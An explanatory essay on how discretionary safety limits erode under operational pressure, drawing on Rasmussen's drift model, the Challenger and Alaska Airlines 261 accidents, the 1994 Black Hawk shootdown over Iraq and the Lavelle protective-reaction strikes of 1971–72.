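# How safety limits that depend on individual judgment erode under operational pressure

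## Discretionary limits and the theory of drift

A safety limit is a restriction on dangerous work that keeps harm unlikely, such as a maximum speed or a requirement that a second nurse check a dose. Laws or orders from superiors set some limits, and engineers build others into equipment. Many depend only on the choice of one officer, engineer or executive, who could drop the limit without asking anyone. Safety scientists, who study accidents in industry, transport and medicine, have tried for decades to explain why limits loosen when people have to work faster or spend less. They call this loosening "drift", in which practice gradually moves away from a limit without anyone deciding to abandon it.

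Drift matters most under operational pressure, meaning demands of speed, volume, survival, schedule or competition that make a limit hard to keep. Armies and police departments have long experience of such pressure, and companies that build AI systems now have some too. Each has to decide whether to leave a limit to a person's judgment, write it into a rule or build it into a machine. The theory of drift is relevant to that choice, although it was developed around chemical plants, ferries and space shuttles.

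### One speed limit, held three ways

Three kinds of limit could apply to a delivery van that should not go faster than 60 miles an hour. If the driver simply decides to stay under 60, that is a discretionary limit, a restriction that lasts only as long as a person with the power to lift it chooses to keep it. If the legislature makes 60 the legal maximum, the limit is a written rule, which a higher authority has recorded and which the driver can break but cannot lift alone. If the van's owner fits a governor, a device that holds the engine back once the van reaches 60, the limit is a technical lock, a restriction in equipment or software that the user cannot remove without someone else's key or permission.

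| How the van stays under 60 | Who can lift the limit | Record of the lifting | When a new driver takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's own decision (discretionary limit) | The driver, at any moment | None | The limit leaves with the old driver |
| Legal maximum (written rule) | The legislature | An amended law | The limit stays |
| Governor (technical lock) | The owner, or whoever holds the key | Usually a workshop entry or a broken seal | The limit stays |

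Breaking a limit is different from lifting it. A driver who does 75 under a legal maximum of 60 has broken a rule that still stands, and a camera may catch it. But if a driver has always kept to 60 by choice, deciding that 75 is fine today breaks no rule, and no one else may know that the limit existed. If the driver decides the same thing on most days, the limit is gone, though it didn't end on any particular date.

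Discretion still has its uses. A driver whose vehicle has a speed governor cannot exceed the set speed to get clear of a skidding truck. Rigid limits have drawbacks in every case their designers failed to foresee, which is one reason organizations leave so much to judgment. Most real limits also combine rules with discretion. When a depot manager tells drivers to stay under 60, the drivers must follow a rule, but it can be changed by the manager, who hears from customers about late parcels. It is therefore useful to ask of any limit whether the person who can lift it also feels the pressure.

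Armed forces deliberately combine written rules with discretionary limits. Rules of engagement are orders that set when, where and against whom they may use force. Phillips (1993), in *Rules of Engagement*, sorts the purposes of these orders into legal, political and military ones. American pilots who bombed Libya in 1986 could make only one pass over their targets because political leaders did not want captured airmen. Approval authority is the rank or post whose consent an attack requires, and governments sometimes reserve it for very senior officials. Under a US executive order, only the president can approve the first use of riot control agents in war. Martins (1994), in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, described how the American orders passed from the Joint Chiefs of Staff through as many as nine lower levels of command. Each commander could tighten them but not loosen them, and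 from the company down commanders passed them on by word of mouth. A captain could therefore add a discretionary limit to a written rule and later remove it, leaving no document to show that it had ever applied.

### Rasmussen's model

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen worked on industrial safety for decades at Risø National Laboratory. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he objected to explaining accidents as strings of human error. He cited court reports on the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, and argued that whole organizations had slowly migrated toward an accident as they tried to cut costs.

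His model has no equations. It represents every possible way of doing a job as a point on a map, with three boundaries around the usable area. An organization that crosses the first loses money until it fails. Crossing the second gives the staff more work than they can do. The third marks the end of safe performance, and people who cross it may be unable to get back.

No instruction covers every detail, so staff fill the gaps themselves and try small variations from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the jostling of gas molecules. Managers encourage the cheaper variations, which moves the work away from the cost boundary, and staff keep the easier ones, which moves it away from the workload boundary. Both movements lead toward the safety boundary, and no equally constant pressure opposes them. Eventually an ordinary variation, much like hundreds before it, takes the work across the safety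 boundary.

Layers of protection make it hard to see how close a plant is to an accident. A well-designed plant has several defenses against the same accident, so a worker who skips one notices no effect. The danger depends on which other defenses colleagues elsewhere have skipped, which the worker has no way of knowing. In Rasmussen's reconstruction of the Zeebrugge accident, the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had each tried to be efficient within their own field, and none could see the whole system. He concluded that layered defenses tend to decay wherever cost pressure dominates.

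Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could counter operational pressure, but only while they continued, because the pressure never stops. He expected more from making the boundary visible to staff and letting them practice near it, and he distrusted wide margins because people tend to use them up. He also did not think that writing a limit down would be enough. Employees practically never follow instructions to the letter, he observed, which is why civil servants can go on strike by doing exactly what the rules require.

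In *Going solid*, a paper on overfull hospitals, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) added a line to the map to show the accepted margin. Because nobody knows exactly where the safety boundary lies, an organization settles on a margin some way short of it and treats that margin as the limit. A discretionary limit is a margin of this kind. When people cross it now and then without an accident, the accepted margin moves outward, until staff routinely work where they once went only by exception. At one hospital, staff had got used to starting anesthesia before an intensive-care bed was free because they expected one to open up. One day none did, and the team had to call off the operation with the patient already anesthetized. A painful and public accident pulls the margin back in, but without one, Cook and Rasmussen write, no one gets unambiguous information about where the real boundary is.

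Modelers have since simulated Rasmussen's account of an organization under pressure to perform on a computer, and the simulation reproduced the creep he described. The result supports his reasoning that these pressures, if they work as he supposed, are enough to produce drift. Evidence from real organizations is needed to establish whether they do.

### Challenger and Alaska Airlines 261

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, after hot gas leaked past the O-rings, rubber seals between the segments of a booster rocket. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) recount the history of those seals in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. Engineers had found erosion on the primary O-rings after 14 of the 24 earlier missions, including nine of the last ten. NASA classed the seals as Criticality 1, meaning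 that their failure would probably cost lives or the vehicle. This classification was supposed to constrain launches, but managers repeatedly waived the constraint. On the eve of the launch, with a forecast of about −1 °C, engineers at the contractor warned that the seals might not work in the cold. The engineers had no adequate data below 12 °C, and managers took this to mean that the danger was unproven, although it also meant that nobody had shown the launch to be safe.

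In her 1996 book on the disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term normalization of deviance for the process by which a departure from a safety norm comes to look normal because no disaster has followed. Each safe return with a damaged seal set a new baseline, and slightly worse damage then seemed a small step. A manager of the booster program said afterward that erosion, once accepted and expected, "was no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight". On Vaughan's account, people inside NASA had largely stopped perceiving the danger, rather than knowingly gambling with it. The agency later repeated the pattern with the shuttle Columbia. Foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 30 missions before a piece of it holed the wing in 2003, and only months earlier officials had downgraded foam loss from an in-flight anomaly to an "action item".

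The written O-ring constraint worked more like a discretionary limit, because NASA's own managers could waive it and they had a schedule to keep.

A limit can also drift through changes that are all formally approved. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* traces the maintenance history of the Alaska Airlines MD-80 that crashed off California in 2000. On that aircraft, a nut moving along a screw controls the angle of the horizontal tail. Without grease, the nut's thread wears away, and if the thread fails, the crew can no longer control the plane. In the 1960s the manufacturer, Douglas, advised airlines to grease the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours, and after early reports of heavy wear it recommended a wear check every 3,600 hours. Over the following decades, committees of airlines, manufacturers and regulators lengthened the maintenance intervals one step at a time.

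| Year | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s (manufacturer's advice) | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

No step broke a rule, and the regulator agreed to the longer intervals between wear checks. At the aircraft's last check, in 1997, the play between nut and screw was exactly the permitted maximum of 0.040 inch. Mechanics checked again within the week, got a better figure and released the plane. Technicians had never been required to keep these measurements, so nobody could track the wear from year to year. A mechanic did the greasing at night from the basket of a lift truck, reaching through panels too small to see into, and did not report these awkward conditions because they had always been part of the job.

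Dekker calls such a history "drift into failure" and attributes it to an imbalance of information. An airline that greases less often can measure its savings immediately, but it cannot see how much safety it has given up, and each safe landing seems to confirm that it gave up none. Alaska Airlines lengthened the written interval itself. Scott Snook's related idea of "practical drift" covers cases where the written procedure stays the same and local practice slowly moves away from it.

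### Evidence beyond the famous accidents

The literature has plenty of persuasive stories like these. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases for work on normalization of deviance in dangerous industries and kept 33 of 147 papers. The same factors recurred across hospitals, oil rigs and railways: pressure to produce, the example set by leaders, badly designed procedures, and long stretches without bad consequences. But 13 of the 33 papers are conceptual articles, and most of the others are case studies or reanalyses of accident reports and malpractice claims. The reviewers did not grade the quality of the evidence because the usual grading tools do not fit conceptual papers. Their review shows how widely specialists use the idea, but readers cannot use it to estimate how often limits drift or what share of drifting limits end in harm.

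A few of the studies they cite come closer to observing drift as it happens. Train drivers had gradually changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could move faster, which made them more likely to pass a stop signal. Experienced pilots said that they had grown used to bad weather, and they took more risks in it than newer colleagues did. In the shuttle program, staff reported fewer anomalies over time before both disasters, and the researchers who counted the reports suspect that staff had stopped reporting problems rather than fixed them. New safety equipment can make matters worse if workers treat it as the solution to a hazard and drop the precautions they took before.

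Experiments avoid one weakness of accident stories because the experimenter decides beforehand who learns what. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied near misses, events in which only chance prevented a failure. They argue that managers count a near miss as a success and feel safer because of it. In one experiment, they showed participants failure data on a screen and gave only one of the groups a further paragraph about near misses. Those who read it tended to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate. This matters for limits because an engineer may quote the same failure rate as last year and still be less afraid of it. Reading a paragraph on a screen is a weak imitation of seeing damaged seals return from 14 missions, and the size of the effect in the laboratory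 is a poor guide to its size at a launch site.

### How a careful engineer comes to drop a good limit

Drift can occur even when the person in charge of a limit is careful and unbiased. An engineer might oversee a limit that staff may exceed, with permission, when a job is urgent. Each exception brings a benefit B and carries a probability p of a harm of size L. Lifting the limit is worthwhile only if p × L is smaller than B, that is, if p is below B/L. If B/L is 2%, the engineer keeps the limit until the estimated risk falls below 2%.

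The engineer does not know p, and starts from an estimate of 5%, held about as firmly as if one exception in twenty had done harm. Statisticians would write this starting belief as a Beta(1,19) distribution. After n exceptions without harm, Bayes's rule gives a new estimate:

estimated risk = 1 / (20 + n)

At the 30th harmless exception the estimate is exactly 2%. At the 31st it drops below, and the engineer lifts the limit.

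If the true risk is 3%, the limit should stay, but the chance of 31 harmless exceptions in a row is still 0.97³¹, or about 39%. So about 39 of every 100 teams in this position will drop a limit they should keep, even though each has done its arithmetic correctly. If they go on making exceptions, the first harmful one will come after about 33 more, on average. A single accident during the first 31 exceptions would have delayed the decision to drop the limit, because with one harm on record the estimate is 2/(20 + n), which takes 81 exceptions to fall below 2%.

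Suppose next that a deadline doubles the benefit of an exception. The engineer's threshold rises to 4%, so six harmless exceptions are now enough for a team to drop the limit. With a true risk of 3%, 0.97⁶, or 83%, of teams get that far. They are right to drop the limit if the benefit has doubled for everybody, including the people exposed to the harm, because a 3% risk is then acceptable. If it has doubled only for the engineer, the proper threshold is still 2%, and these teams have mistakenly dropped a limit that other people were relying on.

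These figures assume that every exception carries the same risk, that outcomes are independent, and that the engineer hears of each exception and recognizes harm at once. Real work often violates these assumptions. Challenger violated the first, since launches in mild weather revealed little about the risk of a launch near freezing. NASA's managers also counted flights with eroded seals as harmless, although the erosion was evidence of danger. The strength of the starting belief matters even more. An engineer who starts with the same 5% estimate but holds it five times as firmly, a Beta(5,95) distribution, needs 151 harmless exceptions, and only about 1% of teams reach that point without an accident. Someone who remembers the last disaster may hold the belief that firmly, but a successor who has only read about it probably does not, and a discretionary limit passes from one to the other with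 no record of the reason for it.

A written rule would require a higher authority to agree before anyone drops the limit. If that authority starts from the same belief and sees the same record of exceptions without harm, it will also agree at the 31st exception. Something similar happened with the Alaska Airlines wear checks, where the regulator accepted each extension. The added approval slows drift only if the higher authority has other information, a firmer starting belief or less to gain from the exception.

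### The hindsight objection

Some of the sharpest criticism of drift theory comes from inside the field. The overview *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes Dekker's remark that as many departures from procedure may lie behind safe outcomes as behind accidents. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel goes further and argues that variation at work is normally "a drift to success", in which people gradually learn to handle uncertainty. Investigators work backward from an accident and find departures from procedure because departures are everywhere. They don't examine the airlines that stretched a maintenance interval and had no crash. Rasmussen acknowledged in 1997 that after any accident it is easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice.

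The worked example supports the critics more than one might expect. It fixed the true risk at 3%. Suppose instead that risks vary from one workplace to another, and that the engineer's Beta(1,19) describes the spread correctly. Then about 64% of the teams that lift the limit after 31 harmless exceptions have a true risk below 2% and are right to lift it, so a safety officer who forbade every such change would usually be wrong. The other 36% have the same record when they decide, so nobody can use it to identify them. If pressure leads teams to lift the limit after only six harmless exceptions, about 60% of them have a true risk above 2%.

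Defenders of drift theory can therefore grant that most local adaptations are harmless. They claim that success makes the harmful ones hard to recognize, and that the share of harmful ones grows as pressure increases. Some of the evidence for this does not depend on hindsight. Dillon and Tinsley gave participants near-miss information before they made their choices, and the contractor's engineers objected to the Challenger launch the night before it. A better answer to the hindsight objection would be to measure drift as it happens and to state in advance which limit people are approaching.

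Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, begins to do this for software. When one program's request to another fails, the program can retry it. Retries rescue failed requests but add load, so engineers cap the share of all attempts that may be retries. In two of Krasnovsky's test runs the share was 16.67%, against a cap of 50%, but it had just fallen to that level in one run and just risen to it in the other. An engineer looking only at the current figure would have missed this difference. The method also distinguishes a change in behavior from a change in the limit. When Krasnovsky lowered the cap to 20%, the calculated distance to the limit shrank from 1.394 to 0.193 on the method's own scale, although the software's behavior had not changed. At Alaska Airlines the limit that changed was the interval, so anyone who checked only whether mechanics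 kept to the current schedule could have missed the whole history in the table above.

The work is preliminary. Krasnovsky scripted the faults in the test runs, has not yet shown that crossing the caps leads to service failures, and does not measure organizational pressure. The method also needs a declared limit, because an observer cannot measure the distance to a limit that exists only in one engineer's head.

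## The 1994 shootdown of two US Army helicopters over Iraq

Commanders had written down nearly all the limits on American pilots over northern Iraq in 1994. A coalition had been protecting Kurdish refugees there since April 1991 under Operation Provide Comfort, and it barred Iraqi aircraft from a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. Senior officials, including the secretary of defense, had approved the rules of engagement. *Fratricide* (Owskey, 1996) reports that people regularly praised those rules as perfect for the job.

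On April 14, 1994, two Army Black Hawk helicopters took off from Zakhu, about six miles inside Iraq, for the town of Irbil. They carried American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser, and were going deeper into the zone than usual so that a new commander could meet local leaders. An AWACS, a radar aircraft whose controllers direct other planes, was flying over Turkey, and its crew knew about the helicopters. About 25 minutes later, two Air Force F-15 fighters entered the zone to check it for hostile aircraft. Their pilots did not know any helicopters were there.

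Within two minutes the lead pilot had a low, slow aircraft on his radar. He reported it to the AWACS, and a controller answered that he saw nothing at that spot. After a second report the controller said he had a radar return there, but he did not mention friendly helicopters. The pilots queried the aircraft electronically and got no lasting friendly reply. The lead pilot then flew past at about 450 knots and took the helicopters for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. He asked his wingman to confirm this. The wingman answered "tally two", which the lead pilot understood as confirmation. The wingman later testified that he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. About eight minutes after the first radar contact, the pilots shot down both helicopters, one each, killing all 26 people aboard.

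### Six safeguards

An Air Force official who worked on the disciplinary cases counted more than 130 separate mistakes, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force investigation by GAO, Congress's audit office. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* compares the written orders with the crews' testimony and finds that many of the departures from the orders were habitual rather than accidental.

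| Safeguard | What the orders required | What units did | Known age of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Identify an aircraft before attacking, and allow for identification problems, defectors and aircraft in distress | Some pilots knew only that they could shoot down Iraqi military aircraft in the zone | Unknown; the rules dated from 1991 |
| Identification codes | Change to the Iraq code on entering the zone | Army helicopters kept the code for Turkey | Unknown, but an established custom |
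| Radio | Use one frequency throughout the zone | Helicopters stayed on the frequency for the flight in from Turkey | At least six months |
| Flight orders | List every flight, and send fighters in first | Orders gave no times or routes for helicopters, which went in before the fighters | About two and a half years for the missing details |
| Visual identification | Be certain that the aircraft is hostile | Each pilot made one fast pass | No earlier case known |
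| Radar crew | Track friendly aircraft and warn the fighters, whose pilots must report unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard | Controllers did not pass the helicopters on to the colleague in charge of the zone, and the pilots did not report to the officer | Unknown for the controllers, at least a week for the pilots |

When investigators asked one airman whether the rules of engagement required him to consider identification difficulties, he said they had no provision for that. Eflein argues that the written rules were also too loose. They let pilots destroy any Iraqi military aircraft, whatever it was doing. That made some sense against fighters, but no Iraqi helicopter had entered the zone since the ban began, and the last intruder of any kind had been a jet in January 1993. She found no sign that anyone had reviewed the rules in the meantime.

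Electronic identification, in which an aircraft's transponder answers a fighter's query with a coded signal, also failed. The helicopters were still using the code for Turkey inside Iraq. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they did the same and that no one had told them it was wrong. The president of the accident board blamed this code for the missing reply, but a later Air Force analysis found that an F-15 with the settings the pilots described should have displayed a reply whatever the code. A second, encrypted signal showed as friendly for about a second and then stopped, and GAO could not establish why. The helicopters were correctly sending a third code, which the orders made a primary means of identification, but the F-15 pilots could not check it because their flight sheet did not list it. A technical lock that blocked missiles against any aircraft giving a friendly reply would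 not have saved the helicopters, because the F-15s received no lasting reply.

Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, point out that the helicopter crews could not have spoken to the fighters even on the right frequency, because the F-15 radios used an anti-jamming mode that the Army radios lacked. The orders told F-15 pilots to switch this mode off when talking to several other types of aircraft, but Black Hawks were not on the list. The task force commander testified that staff had described the helicopters' separate frequency to him as a safety measure, needed because of this incompatibility. In October 1993 helicopter pilots had complained that fighter radars kept locking onto them and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters, but they did not get new radios until after the shootdown.

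The gap in the flight orders began in September 1991, when the coalition withdrew most of its ground force and the officer responsible for coordinating helicopter flights left with it. Nobody took over the job or revised the operation's plan. From then on, the daily order listed helicopters only as flying "as required". Fighter squadrons could not use this entry, so they left it off the sheet that pilots carried on their knees. Because the helicopters flew to Zakhu so often, staff had also excused them from waiting for the fighters, but did not tell the F-15 pilots.

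Much therefore depended on the visual check. The lead pilot looked at the helicopters for three to four seconds, and the wingman, who was farther away, looked for two to three. Their training photographs showed Black Hawks from the ground and without external fuel tanks. These two helicopters carried tanks, which looked like a Hind's weapon mounts. The same squadron had once met a Russian aircraft that was not on the squadron's flight sheet and had correctly identified it by sight. Officers complained at meetings about the missing information, but the orders for helicopters did not improve. The visual check had made up for bad orders, much as one layer of protection hides the loss of another in Rasmussen's model.

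On the AWACS, the controller who handled aircraft on the way in normally kept control of the helicopters instead of passing them to the controller for the zone. They rarely went far past the border, and handing them over twice probably looked like wasted effort. On April 14 he believed they were still near the border. Their pilots had given him the code word for Irbil, but he did not know which town it meant and did not look it up. The AWACS crew was flying its first mission together. One of the experienced staff who had come along to help was on a break in the galley, and another was napping.

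An officer called the Airborne Command Element was also aboard and had the authority to stop an attack. A week before the shootdown, the officer on duty overheard two F-15 pilots preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft that he judged to be outside the zone, and told them to "knock off". They ignored several calls and turned back only when he ordered them to return to their patrol point or go home. The director of operations then told the F-15 detachment that the Airborne Command Element's word was final. On April 14, the officer on duty heard the intercept and wondered whether it was an Iraqi trap. He expected the pilots to ask for guidance, but they fired before he did anything.

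The F-15 pilots had no need to hurry. The helicopters were so slow that the F-15s could have flown back to Turkey, refueled and returned before the helicopters crossed the 36th parallel. The task force commander blamed the pilots' haste on a rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had scored the operation's only kill and every kill over Bosnia. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s, and calling the command officer would have slowed the engagement. If the commander was right, the operational pressure on the two pilots was competition from their own side. His explanation is hard to check because the pilots gave their accounts under threat of prosecution.

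### Practical drift

Scott Snook used this accident to develop the idea of practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He starts with planners, who write rules for the whole system. Since any two units might meet at any time, the planners give everyone in the zone the same code and frequency.

For long periods, the units hardly met. The helicopters flew low and near the border while the F-15s flew high, and on an ordinary day neither needed to know which frequency the other used. Rules for encounters that never happened began to look like needless work, so each unit adjusted them to suit its own job. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes Snook as saying that such habits become "legitimized through unremarkable repetition". By April 1994, the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident.

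Then something brings the units together, and each relies on the others to follow the written rules even though it has stopped following some of them itself. The F-15 pilots treated the missing reply as evidence that the helicopters were not friendly because the orders required every friendly aircraft in the zone to be on the Iraq code. A rule that one unit has dropped can therefore be more dangerous than no rule if another unit still relies on it. In Vaughan's account of NASA, people saw the damaged seals and got used to them, but hardly anyone in the Iraq operation could see the full departure from the rules because each unit knew only its own part.

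AWACS crews came for about 30 days at a time, but the newcomers did not return to the written rules. Experienced staff flew with each new crew, partly to explain how things were really done in the zone, so local habits outlasted the people who started them.

"Drift" may be the wrong word for some of these adjustments, which were deliberate and skilled. There was a reason for the separate helicopter frequency. The head of an F-16 squadron, whose pilots sometimes flew low, went out of his way to get the helicopter schedules. The F-15s did not fly low missions, and their squadron leader did not ask for the schedules. The task force commander, a general, flew with the F-16s, saw the schedules at their briefings and assumed that every squadron had them. The F-16 squadron's initiative thus kept him from seeing a danger to the helicopters that he could have removed. Whether a unit told the others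 about a change mattered more to the safety of the people aboard the Black Hawks than whether the change was deliberate.

### Leveson's analysis

An Air Force task force concluded that the AWACS crew's poor awareness of the airspace and the pilots' misidentification of the helicopters had contributed to the accident. It saw no sign of a larger problem in the service. Leveson and colleagues thought this kind of explanation stopped at too low a level of the organization. They treat safety as a set of constraints that each level has to enforce on the one below, and ask why enforcement failed at every level. The pilots had to know who else was in the zone, and the AWACS crew had to keep them from mistaking friendly aircraft for enemy aircraft. The commanders had to supply accurate schedules, compatible radios and consistent procedures, and check that local practices stayed within safe limits.

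Commanders can do this only if they learn what happens in the units under them. The task force commander often rode in the helicopters, and from there the AWACS seemed to be tracking them well. He knew he had too little insight into the F-15s and asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff. A superior said he could not spare one, and the staff did not get one until after the shootdown.

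Snook attributes the missed handover to a broken computer terminal that separated two controllers who usually sat side by side. Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers did not hand over helicopters even when they sat together, and that nobody had ever written a handover procedure for them. If so, the crew was improvising, with no rule to drift from. The radio list that left out Black Hawks is a similar case, which suggests that practical drift explains only part of the accident.

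### What would have prevented it

If Snook is right, commanders should have enforced the written rules, or rewritten them to match what people did, before the units had to rely on each other. A joint rehearsal of helicopters, fighters and controllers would probably have exposed the mismatched codes and radios. In Leveson and colleagues' view, the command itself should have coordinated the two services' equipment and audited what crews were doing.

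The changes commanders made after the shootdown fit both accounts. They put helicopter flight times into the daily order, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on the helicopters' rotor blades. Controllers had to confirm by voice that an aircraft's encrypted signal worked before the aircraft entered the zone. Commanders also tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters. Because they made these changes together, it is impossible to tell from the aftermath which mattered most.

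Eflein would have gone further with the rules of engagement. As she reads the orders, the pilots did not need clearance before firing, whereas Leveson and colleagues read them as requiring the command officer's approval. If the officer can only veto an attack, pilots might fire before he decides, but if he has to approve it, they must wait. Pilots over Bosnia needed radio permission from a headquarters in Italy. GAO, however, thought it hard to predict whether a direct call to the command officer would have changed the outcome.

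Even a stricter rule would have depended on pilots following it, and these two had skipped a required report even though the director of operations had restated the requirement only days before. Putting a limit in writing did not ensure that people followed it. On April 14 the orders still required the common code and the common frequency, but the code had lapsed because nobody corrected the helicopter crews who did not use it. Commanders had allowed the helicopters to use a different frequency without changing the written rule or adapting the F-15s' radio procedures. The command officer's written authority worked on the day of the "knock off" call only because the man on duty was listening and insisted. A week later, the officer in the same post judged that he could wait.

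## Self-defense as an exception: North Vietnam 1971–72 and Syria 2014–19

Rules of engagement that require forces to get permission before striking usually include an exception for self-defense, because people under fire cannot wait for an answer. A defensive strike therefore needs less approval than an offensive one. Often the person who wants to make the strike also judges whether it is defensive. That person cannot lift the written rule but can decide how much the exception covers, which makes the exception's boundary a discretionary limit.

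The exception is hard to word more tightly. An article that the U.S. Naval Institute published after American fighters shot down two Libyan jets in 1989 argues that the only clear line is the one an opponent crosses by firing first. But waiting for that can be fatal. After an Iraqi missile attack on the frigate Stark in May 1987, the Navy told its commanders in the Persian Gulf that they did not have to be shot at before defending themselves. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down. The article still concludes that no wording can replace the judgment of the person on the scene.

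### Protective reaction

The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in 1968 to encourage peace talks, but it kept sending unarmed reconnaissance planes over the country. When the North Vietnamese shot one down that November, the Air Force began sending fighters with them. The fighters could attack any missile or gun site that fired at them, in what the military called a "protective reaction" strike. Fighters later carried a receiver that sounded a tone when a missile site's radar locked on, and the rule was extended to sites that had locked on but not yet fired. *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* (Clodfelter, 2026) quotes the rule in force by 1971, which let fighters strike a site in the southern part of North Vietnam that "fires at or is activated against" American aircraft.

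General John Lavelle took over the Seventh Air Force, which ran the Air Force's share of the war from Saigon, in the summer of 1971, as North Vietnam was preparing to invade the South. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lavelle* (2006), North Vietnamese crews fired more than 200 missiles at American aircraft between November and February, compared with about 20 in the same months a year earlier. North Vietnam had also linked its long-range search radars to the missile sites. A site could now track a plane with data from a distant radar that the cockpit receiver could not detect. It could then wait until launch to switch on its own radar, which gave pilots almost no warning.

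Because the search radars were always on, Lavelle concluded that the system was "activated against" every American plane that entered North Vietnam. On that reading, every flight met the condition for a defensive strike before it took off. His staff began to plan these strikes in advance, down to the dive angles. General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, later objected that the pilots had orders to hit a chosen target whether or not the enemy reacted, and that some targets were not air defenses at all. Lavelle admitted that in some cases his interpretations were "probably beyond the literal intention of the rules".

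Lavelle could have kept to the letter of the rule by trolling, which meant sending planes into defended areas as bait and striking once the enemy fired. He said Navy fliers did this, but he thought it was too dangerous for his own crews. Trolling suggests that even an exception with an observable trigger can be abused if the people bound by the rule can provoke the trigger.

### The false reports

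On January 23, 1972, Lavelle's staff expected North Vietnamese fighters to attack American B-52 bombers from an airfield at Dong Hoi. His aircraft bombed the runway, and the lead pilot radioed that there had been no enemy reaction. Lavelle, who was directing the mission from the command post, said they could not report "no reaction". He later explained that he wanted the crew to report hostile radar. But his operations chief, Major General Alton Slay, told the wing at Udorn in Thailand to report enemy reaction every time, whether or not there had been any.

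The official mission form offered four kinds of reaction (missiles, antiaircraft guns, small arms and enemy fighters) and had no entry for radar. Two days after Dong Hoi, Sergeant Lonnie Franks, an intelligence specialist at Udorn, debriefed two airmen who said nobody had fired at them but they had to report that somebody had. His supervisor told him to "make it look real", so Franks invented 10 to 15 rounds of gunfire. Staff also falsified targets, entering a missile or gun site when crews had bombed a truck or a supply area. The wing commander, Colonel Charles Gabriel, sent the Seventh Air Force a second, restricted message describing what the crews had actually hit.

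Franks wrote to his senator, Harold Hughes of Iowa, because the wing's inspector general, the officer who hears complaints, was also the deputy wing commander and already knew about the matter. The letter reached Ryan on March 8, and the Air Force's inspector general left for Saigon the next day. The inspector general found that Lavelle had ordered 28 missions, or about 147 flights, that broke the rules of engagement. Lavelle thought there were 20 or fewer. He said he had never seen the forms, and he asked three of his officers to reconcile them with the missions he had been ordering. They could not, and he stopped the strikes.

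Ryan called Lavelle to Washington and removed him. On April 7 the Air Force announced that he had retired "for personal and health reasons". Congress and reporters forced it to correct that explanation in May. In October the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 2 against giving Lavelle a third star in retirement, so he kept only two of the four stars he had held. Ryan thought the worst part was that Lavelle had put his subordinates in a position where they had to falsify reports.

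### Whose interpretation was it?

The messages from Washington support the view that Lavelle exceeded his orders. In November 1971 American commanders in the Pacific asked more than once for authority to attack enemy airfields, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, refused. On January 5 Lavelle bombed a radar station at Moc Chau that guided enemy fighters, with the approval of General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam. The Chiefs accepted the logic of the raid but said they were "constrained by the specific operating authorities as written", and told Abrams not to do it again. The raid on Dong Hoi later that month was only the third on the inspector general's list.

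Lavelle had heard something different in private. He testified that the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, told him in Saigon in late 1971 to interpret the rules liberally, not to ask Washington for a ruling, and to count on his support. Laird confirmed much of this in 2007, when he wrote that he had authorized Lavelle to apply the rules "liberally", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fight to vindicate general dies in the Senate* (2010). Lavelle's deputy also brought back a message from a conference in Honolulu, where General John Vogt represented the Joint Chiefs. Lavelle understood Vogt's message to be that field commanders should be more aggressive and that the Chiefs would not question their choice of targets. But Vogt remembered saying that a response could be as large as a commander liked only after the enemy had fired, a condition Lavelle had stopped observing.

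President Nixon went further than Laird. On February 3, 1972, the ambassador in Saigon, Ellsworth Bunker, told him that Abrams wanted to hit missile sites before they locked on. The State Department's tape transcript, *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, records Nixon and Henry Kissinger worrying that a new blanket authority would leak. Nixon decided to "expand the definition of protective reaction to mean preventive reaction" for missile sites but keep the old name, asking, "Who the hell's going to say that they didn't fire?"

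This tape authorizes the raids of February and March less clearly than *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2007) claims. The article, by a retired general and his son, a lawyer who also represented the Lavelle family, treats the tape as unequivocal authorization. But Nixon spoke after the raids of November and January, and only about missile sites. He also wanted a halt from February 17 until March 1, while he visited China, yet the article lists three preplanned missions on February 25. The article also found no direct evidence that Bunker had passed the instruction on.

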